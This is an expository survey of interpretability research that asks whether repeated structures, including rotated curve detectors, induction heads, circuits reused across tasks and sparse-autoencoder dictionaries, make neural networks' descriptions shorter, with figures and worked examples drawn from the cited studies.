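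A merged detector may use one circuit for several shapes rather than a separate copy for each. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), researchers removed weights while preserving a circle detector's response to selected images. The detector's responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, but its responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation depended on a shared set. Only the sets for different rotations provide copies that a template could replace, because the shared set already appears just once in the list of weights.

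### A network with the symmetry built in

If rotated copies matter to image recognition, a network that must store rotated features as templates should learn many of the same features as an ordinary network. Olah and colleagues tested this by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to come in families of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp bulges, and fur parting in a particular direction, all of which have counterparts among InceptionV1's rotated families.

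The result supports the team's reading of the original network, because building the new network tested whether the patterns they saw were really there. It is weaker evidence about compression. A network of this kind needs to store only one template per family, but the team made no effort to tune theirs, and its accuracy was "abysmal". The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can perform as well without separate copies. The small differences between InceptionV1's copies could be noise or could be useful.

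### The hand-written circuit

Lillicrap and Kording's test asks people to write a network without training it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) succeeded at this on a small scale in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of an artificial curve circuit by hand, using their account of how curve detection works and without copying the trained weights. According to Olah, the reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights.

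The circuit has about 50,000 weights. Its neurons respond much like the trained detectors to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, but they are less robust to colour and texture. The program captures the geometry of curve detection but omits many of the connections that let the trained detectors work on real photographs.

Equivariance made the work manageable, by one estimate reducing the amount a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. The template for ten detectors can account for a factor of ten at most, so the estimate must also count repetition elsewhere, and many neurons in earlier layers do come in rotated families. But the estimate measures human effort, and the reduction in bits may be much smaller. A description that recovers InceptionV1's own weights would need the program plus a correction for every weight that differs. Cammarata and colleagues compared the two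 circuits by their responses. Circuits with similar responses can have quite different weights, so the comparison does not measure how large those corrections would be.

The failure on colour and texture shows that a description would need some of the corrections even if it only had to preserve behaviour. The experiment supports at most the conclusion that a short program can specify the main part of one circuit's behaviour.

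### Gaps, exceptions and unsorted neurons

Besides the curve circuit's main connections from lines and early curves, Olah and colleagues found a long tail of smaller connections to other features, many of them unexplained. They could not rule out that the detectors occasionally fire for some other kind of image, but they concluded that such cases must be rare or weak. They also warned that curve detectors in the same family may differ slightly in their wiring, so someone who understands one and assumes the rest are the same could miss an exception.

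The ten curve detectors also leave gaps, covering two wide ranges of orientation and some narrower ones poorly. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, help fill these gaps but do not fit the template. A description of the layer would have to list these neurons separately or divide the layer in a better way.

The team also surveyed all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and sorted them into families. They suspected that some families reflect real divisions in the network, but they had little confidence in others or had grouped the neurons only for convenience. They studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. Many neurons in mixed3b fit no neat category, often because they seemed to be partway towards detecting an animal's body part while still responding to much else. If a family exists only for convenience, its members may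 share no template, in which case grouping them would not help compress the network.

The survey covered about a tenth of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The team thought the vast majority of early features were equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. Equivariance should be easiest to find in early layers, because an edge or a curve can appear at any angle. Photographs rarely show dogs upside down, and no simple transformation turns a dog into a teapot. The evidence for templates is therefore strongest in the early layers, where Lillicrap and Kording's argument about facts applies least.

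### Ten detectors or one continuous curve

Some of the gaps came from looking only at single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the network with sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Some of these features matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps between them. A double curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a double one. When Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, the double feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew, which suggests that the double feature was partly a product of the method. She described the work as a very early report of examples and did not test systematically how typical they were.

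Her results make the family of curve detectors more regular but also larger. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the separate detectors are parts of a continuous structure. They used blocks of several directions instead of the one direction per feature in a standard sparse autoencoder. One block of 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation, and its activations traced a closed loop as a drawn curve turned through a full circle.

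Fel and colleagues then split the loop into waves, three of which carried 89% of the variation. The wave that repeats once per turn carried 59%, the one that repeats twice 18%, and the one that repeats three times 12%. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which they think explains why some curve-detecting neurons respond to both.

If this is right, the number ten has no special significance. Three waves take up six directions, fewer than the number of curve neurons, and a formula based on the angle could replace a list of copies. The remaining 11% of the variation would still need describing. The finding is also about activations, so it does not yet give a shorter description of the weights that produce the loop.

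Fel and colleagues did measure how many bits blocks save for activations, using DINOv3, a more recent vision model. They added up the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. For the same error, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest.

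Grouping related directions into blocks shortens the description, largely because it takes fewer bits to specify which parts are active. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions each, and 10 blocks are active. Specifying the active blocks takes log₂ C(10,000, 10), or about 111 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Specifying 30 separate directions out of 30,000 takes about 338 bits. The description is shorter even when the directions are not copies of one another.

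### Curve detectors in other vision networks

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three image networks with different architectures. High-low frequency detectors occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, close to their position in InceptionV1. The team also found candidates in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects. For the high-low frequency detectors, they checked the weights in three other networks and found the same two groups of inputs, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures.

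Olah and colleagues called this evidence for universality anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. These networks were also all convolutional, so their shared architecture could explain some of the similarity.

Families of rotated curve detectors can also form in vision transformers, which process image patches with attention instead of convolution. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers annotated 6,600 features from three such models by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full range. The researchers identified these detectors by their responses to drawn curves and did not compare the weights behind them, so it remains unclear whether the transformer also builds them from a common template.

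The same researchers traced circuits through the features that mattered most for classifying an image. In the standard vision transformer, these circuits reproduced about 94% of the model's score for the target class, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. The figures for the other two models were 85% and 82%. Each circuit gives a short description of an individual classification, but the circuits do not by themselves shorten the description of the whole model.

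## Induction heads and the reuse of attention heads across tasks

The best-known recurring part of language models is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. A network usually contains several induction heads, which could make its weights compressible if the heads are near copies. Each head also helps with many tasks, which can shorten an explanation of how the network does those tasks but doesn't make the weights more compressible.

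### How an induction head works

When a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation. More generally, after a sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely. It does this even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it can't depend on a stored table of word pairs.

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. For the token at position i, with vector xᵢ, an attention head scores each available position j:

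score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

The vector W_Q xᵢ is the query and W_K xⱼ is the key. The head converts the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, and then adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head's query and key matrices (W_Q and W_K) determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices (W_V and W_O) determine what it copies from there.

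Induction takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a record of A to B's vector, in effect "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head's query represents A. Its key at B represents the token before B, which is also A, so the two match and the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices carry B forward and raise its probability as the next token.

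An induction head needs at least two layers, because B's vector contains no information about A until a head in an earlier layer adds it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues confirmed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. They also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. A catalogue that describes wiring would need separate entries for the two mechanisms, although the heads behave alike.

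Researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. In their larger models, a few heads attended to the right token but lowered its probability, so they did not count as induction heads.

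### Causal and correlational evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases but worse when a repeated word was followed by a new one, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had mentioned only "Mrs Dursley".

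This evidence is correlational, and both changes could have a common cause, such as the models learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to combine each token's key with the previous token's key, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than with the original architecture.

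The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in trained models. In small models without layers of neurons, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with those layers, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. The largest models were not ablated, and at most 15 snapshots of their training were available. For those models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlation and on analogy with the small models.

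### Function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short" for antonyms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task. Adding that output to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

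To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output a over intact prompts for the same task:

score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output a) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. The damage from ablating induction heads could therefore come from heads that play both roles.

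In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore mostly about the definition of in-context learning. A short account of induction explains much of how small models use repeated text, but little of how larger models learn tasks from examples.

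Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no induction head started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads always mix several functions, but that would make it hard to explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms performance.

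A later method supports the idea that such heads perform a distinct kind of computation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) looked for heads whose output on a task differs most from what their average attention predicts. Function vectors built from these heads worked about as well as those built from heads selected by causal tests, though the two methods did not necessarily select the same heads.

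### How many heads are induction heads

The number depends on the test as well as on the model.

| Model | Heads | Induction heads | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 16 | 11% | Repeated random tokens |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 4 | 3% | Role in one task |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 4 named | At least 2% | Survey of context-dependent heads |
| Ordinary 1.7B models | 768 | 13–15 | About 2% | Induction score above 0.3 |
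| 1.7B models with a copying head | 768 | 4 | 0.5% | Induction score above 0.3 |

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) identified 16 induction heads in GPT-2 small, along with 11 previous-token heads and 3 heads that check whether the current token has already appeared. Together these make up 21% of the model's heads. The count of 4 comes from a study of a single task, described below. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a list that includes only two of those four heads and adds the highest-scoring heads for each type. Adler and colleagues named four induction heads in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, without attempting a full count. Yin and Steinhardt's top 2% is a cut-off they chose, not a count.

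The last two rows come from *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), which trained pairs of models with the same data and settings. One model in each pair had an extra output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it. Models with this component formed 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15, and usually concentrated induction in a single strong head. With full or mixed attention, they also repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer.

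Ordinary models therefore seem to use a dozen or so heads for a function that one dedicated component can largely perform. A catalogue could exploit this repetition only if the heads' weights are similar, but Godey and Artzi compared only their attention patterns.

Researchers have also named other types of head. Successor heads promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

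### The indirect-object circuit

Heads of several types work together when GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 heads, or 18% of the model's total, in seven classes:

- Duplicate-token heads, previous-token heads and induction heads together detect that "John" has occurred twice.
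- S-inhibition heads pass this on to later heads, which then attend less to "John", the subject.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name-mover heads lower the probability of the names they attend to.
- Backup name-mover heads take over some of the copying when researchers remove the main name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, whether it leaves out any heads that matter, and whether it includes any it doesn't need. The results supported their account but also revealed gaps. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%, so a full description would also have to reproduce its errors in the remaining fifth of cases.

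A circuit for one task does little to shorten the description of a model that performs thousands of tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the worst case, in which a model would handle every task in its own way and a collection of circuits for all of them would be no easier to interpret than the model itself.

### Reuse in the coloured-objects task

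Merullo and colleagues tested whether the worst case holds in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They found the same indirect-object circuit in this model, with minor differences. They then studied a task whose prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

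They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt and measures the effect along chosen routes through the model. They started from the heads that most affected the answer and worked backwards to the heads that influenced those. The two circuits shared 25 heads. The indirect-object circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover. In their place, the coloured-objects circuit had three "content gatherers", which carry information about the question to the final position.

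The two circuits share 25 heads, which is 78% of the 32 heads found in either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Describing the circuits separately takes 29 + 28 = 57 head descriptions, while describing them together takes 32, which is 44% fewer. This shortens the explanation of the two tasks but doesn't shorten the list of weights.

GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help rule out the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

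The intervention gave the model part of the answer, since the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The gain therefore does not mean the model could have solved the task unaided. But the intervention also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works the same way for colours as for names.

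### Circuit overlap on other tasks

The overlap may be high partly because both tasks involve copying a word from a list of candidates. Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit for another task, completing a range of years with a later year, shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

A broader comparison found little reuse. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for formal tasks, which test grammar, with circuits for functional tasks, which test the use of language for purposes such as reasoning. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Few pairs had even moderate overlap, and formal tasks overlapped with one another no more than with functional ones.

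Counting shared connections is stricter than counting shared heads, because two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently, so the low figures are compatible with much reuse of individual heads. They are stronger evidence against reuse of whole circuits. Reusing whole circuits would shorten the explanations further, because a shared circuit's connections need to be described only once.

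*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a task written in symbols also had an effect when the task was written in ordinary language, which supports partial reuse. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may handle only the answer. The paper also cites a 2024 test of the indirect-object circuit on differently worded prompts, which found that the model reused the circuit but added input connections. The paper concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

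### What the label "induction head" saves

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, or 196,608 weights in total. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 3.1 million bits. A line of code for the induction rule might take 800 bits, nearly 4,000 times fewer. But the rule does not specify the weights, because the head's matrices have to work with the particular vectors that this network uses for tokens and for "preceded by A". A different network could follow the same rule with entirely different weights.

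Under ideal conditions, the weights can be almost as simple as the rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer with 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors representing items and labels. They proved that training can change only 19 numbers, which scale fixed patterns in the weight matrices. In experiments, three of these numbers were enough for induction. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item with the right label, and the third outputs that label. For D = 64, three numbers and a few fixed patterns would replace 114,688 weights.

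The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the data have no preferred directions. The model also stores each head's output separately, whereas ordinary transformers add all outputs into the same residual stream. Muşat and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with some noise, in a more standard two-layer model. Nobody has measured how large the remainder is for an induction head in a large language model.

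*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) provides some evidence about the behaviour that a one-line rule leaves out. It studied 16 heads in Mistral-7B that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying whatever followed the occurrence these heads selected was a good way to predict the model's own next token. Four simple rules that selected the occurrence using only the text each achieved a little over half the improvement that the heads gave. An accurate description would therefore have to explain how the heads select among several earlier occurrences.

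*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced the attention patterns of a growing share of a model's heads with the output of programs and measured the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Using the programs raised perplexity less than removing the heads did, especially when many heads were replaced. But the first heads replaced were largely attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to an uninformative token and can be removed with almost no effect.

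Some heads don't even need a pattern that depends on the text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gave selected heads fixed attention patterns during training:

| Heads with fixed patterns | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.7–0.8% |
| 75% | 2.6–3.3% |

Even random patterns hurt performance little more than averages of real ones. But the heads were chosen because their attention varied little, and the rest of the network could adapt as it trained. The result suggests that a capable model can have much simpler attention than usual, but not that the heads of an ordinary trained model are that simple.

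Adler and colleagues replaced attention in models that had already been trained, which hurt performance much more. They predicted each head's output from its average attention between types of token. Doing this for every head in GPT-2 raised the loss by 2.36 on ordinary text and by 9.19 on prompts that required induction. The table of averages is also large. Covering each pair of 1,000 token types takes a million entries, about five times the number of weights in one GPT-2 small head.

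Programs and fixed patterns replace only the query and key matrices, which usually hold about half of a head's weights, so even a perfect substitute leaves the other half to describe. Compressing induction heads alone could also save only a little. Each head in Godey and Artzi's largest models has 524,288 weights, so 15 induction heads hold less than 0.5% of a model's 1.7 billion weights.

### Heads with several roles and backup heads

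A catalogue of head types works best if each head does one thing. Oskin tested whether each head does by recording where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B directed their attention while the model read passages from four novels. He left out attention sinks, which received 60% of all attention, and sorted most of the rest into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed, and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the main operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention.

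Induction based on exact token matches accounted for 1.7% of the attention outside the sinks, and a version based on the model's internal representations accounted for another 1.7%. Novels may offer fewer opportunities for induction than code or repeated lists, and a small amount of attention can have a large effect on the output. Still, given the census, a single label is unlikely to describe most heads accurately.

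*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) classified 38 of 192 heads in six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B as having a single function. A head qualified if its score for a function was more than 1.5 times the average for those layers, so it can still devote most of its attention to something else.

An attention head with several roles may still follow a single rule. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also help to translate between English, French and German, or to match lines of text that follow the same abstract pattern. They suggest that these heads may follow a more general rule, which is to find a similar earlier context and predict what came next, with exact copying as a special case. This rule is as short as the rule for exact copying, but it relies on the network's learned measure of similarity between contexts. A complete description must include that measure, which may take far longer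 to describe than the rule.

Heads with the same label can also behave differently in different models. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that negative name movers attend to all the names, and suspected that they hedge the model's prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that the negative mover attends only to the repeated name and makes it less likely, which helps the model predict the correct name. A catalogue that gave both heads the same entry would have to record this difference in the remainder.

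Backup heads make a circuit's parts harder to find. If one head compensates when another is missing, removing either alone has little effect, and both may look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues warn that their ablations could underestimate the importance of some heads for this reason. But backups may also be a form of repetition. Eleven of the heads in the indirect-object circuit are name movers or their backups, and one template might describe much of what they do. They are unlikely to be exact copies, because they are active under different conditions, and the five that Adler and colleagues examined had induction scores from 0.15 to 0.45.

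## Dictionaries of learned features

Most attention heads and many neurons do several jobs, so a catalogue of heads and neurons can't give each entry a single meaning. Researchers look for better units with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many dictionary entries are active in several languages and in very different kinds of text, which is good evidence that networks reuse what they compute. Whether using a dictionary makes a description shorter depends largely on whether the dictionary's own size is counted.

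### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, with one number for each dictionary entry, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constants. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in the layer's activations, and z gives the amount of each entry to add. Training adjusts the autoencoder, but not the network, to minimise

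‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds up the values in z, so it favours copies that use few entries. A larger λ makes the copies sparser but less accurate. The penalty also shrinks the values of entries that are needed. Gao and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the k largest values, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the number of active entries rather than the sum of their values.

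As an invented example, take a layer of three neurons whose activations for one token are (1.8, 3.7, 1.5). The dictionary has five entries. Three stand for the single neurons, one is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is active in French text, and one is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and is active on words about size. Two entries nearly reproduce the activations:

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6)

The squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, for a loss of 0.52. The three single-neuron entries would reproduce the activations exactly, but their penalty is 0.1 × (1.8 + 3.7 + 1.5) = 0.7, so training favors the two-entry version, which has the lower loss. Two entries, "French" and "size", therefore describe the activity of all three neurons. People or language models choose these labels by looking at the texts that activate each entry most.

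### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the network computes them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders to fill this gap. A transcoder takes the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, again through a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. The equations stay almost the same, but the error term compares the prediction with the output instead of the input. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 entries each. A transcoder can run in place of the layer, so its weights, unlike a sparse autoencoder's, could in principle replace the layer's weights in a description of the network.

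Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which an entry reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the input at layer l, the entries' values a(l) and the predicted output ŷ(l) are

a(l) = J(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

where J sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. A feature that matters in ten successive layers might need ten entries in separate transcoders but only one here, although that entry needs a column of weights for each layer it writes to.

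Because a cross-layer transcoder can skip layers, it can misrepresent how a model computes its outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested the method on a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoder could replace a computation with several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the right outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary.

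### Entries shared across contexts and languages

The best-known examples of reuse come from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) replaced the model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million entries and traced which entries led to an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. The second path depends on an entry that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

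The same entry is active in texts that contain no explicit sum. It fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and, judging by the earlier rows, should last about 39 minutes, and in a column of costs that rise by a fixed amount. It also fires in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This last result is the strongest because it confirms that the model uses the entry to work out the date.

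To test whether the model reuses entries across languages, they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 entries they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. They then replaced the "antonym" entries with "synonym" entries from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though the substitutes had to be set several times stronger than normal.

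A broader test compared the entries active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. In the middle layers, translations shared many more entries than unrelated paragraphs did, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. This overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. The multilingual entries still tended to promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

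Work from 2026 extends the arithmetic evidence to other models and methods. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for base-10 addition in several tasks with cyclic answers, such as days of the week. The mechanism consists of 28 neurons in a single layer, so the finding doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a circuit located in advance to predict whether a model can solve the same problem in another number format.

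But examples of reuse do not show how common it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured this for six tasks in five models. For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of units that contributed most to the answer, then checked how many of these also mattered in at least half of the other examples. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole layers of neurons, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. The large units recur partly because they are general-purpose, and removing the ones selected for one task damaged other tasks about as much as that task. The paper also found preliminary evidence that using circuits of dictionary entries doesn't solve the problem. An addition entry used for both journals and astronomy may therefore be an unusually good example of reuse.

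This kind of reuse, like the sharing of attention heads across tasks, shortens explanations of what the network does but does not shorten its list of weights.

### The size of the dictionaries

A dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and each entry is itself a long list of numbers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven models in the Qwen family, with 50 or 100 entries active at a time. Multiplying the number of entries by the width of the layer and the number of layers gives the weights in the decoders alone:

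| Model | Layer width | Entries per layer | Layers | Decoder weights | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 28 | 1.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 36 | 9.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 64 | 26.8 billion | 27 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 48 | 12.9 billion | 30 billion |

Including the encoders doubles these figures. The last model looks better only because it has unusually many weights for the width of its layers. In every case the dictionaries' parameters are in addition to the network's own weights, because the dictionaries describe its activations and can't run in its place.

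Transcoders can run in place of a layer, but they are no smaller. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, each layer of neurons has about 79 million weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of several sizes on one of these layers. The smallest, with about 32,000 entries, has about 168 million weights, more than twice as many as the layer. They also studied a transcoder with 262,000 entries, which has 17 times as many weights as the layer.

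Even large dictionaries copy a model's activations imperfectly. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on a single layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. With the copies in place of the layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. On an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The 10% figure is more informative, because zeroing a layer is so destructive that almost any copy scores well on the older measure.

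More recent studies use different measures. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every layer of neurons in an 18-layer model at once. The most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the prompts tested, all of which the original model got right without being very confident. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a good sparse autoencoder explained about 85% of the variance in one layer's activations. Neither figure can be converted into a share of training compute, so they don't show how far dictionaries have improved since the GPT-4 result.

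Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active entries. Successors to today's networks will therefore likely need larger dictionaries than today's networks do.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders and call the result MDL-SAEs. A sender transmits activations to a receiver by sending the decoder once and then a list of active entries for each token. If L₀ entries are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, a token costs at most about

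L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

The calculation for one layer of GPT-2 uses a dictionary of 25,000 entries, with 65 active per token. Each active entry takes 7 bits for its value and about 14.6 bits to identify it, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the dictionary because its reconstructions explain only 93% of the variance in the activations.

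They also consider the sparsest possible dictionary, with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They say it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they got that figure by multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, which is less than the raw activations need. The main problem with this dictionary is that it would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries, which the formula doesn't take into account.

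Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length, but they treat its size as fixed and therefore negligible as the number of tokens grows. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 dictionary. Its decoder has 19.2 million weights, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each, and the dictionary saves about 4,000 bits per token, so the savings exceed the size of the decoder after about 39,000 tokens. But the dictionary compresses the network's activations, not the network itself, and someone who already has GPT-2 and the text can compute those activations exactly without receiving any further bits.

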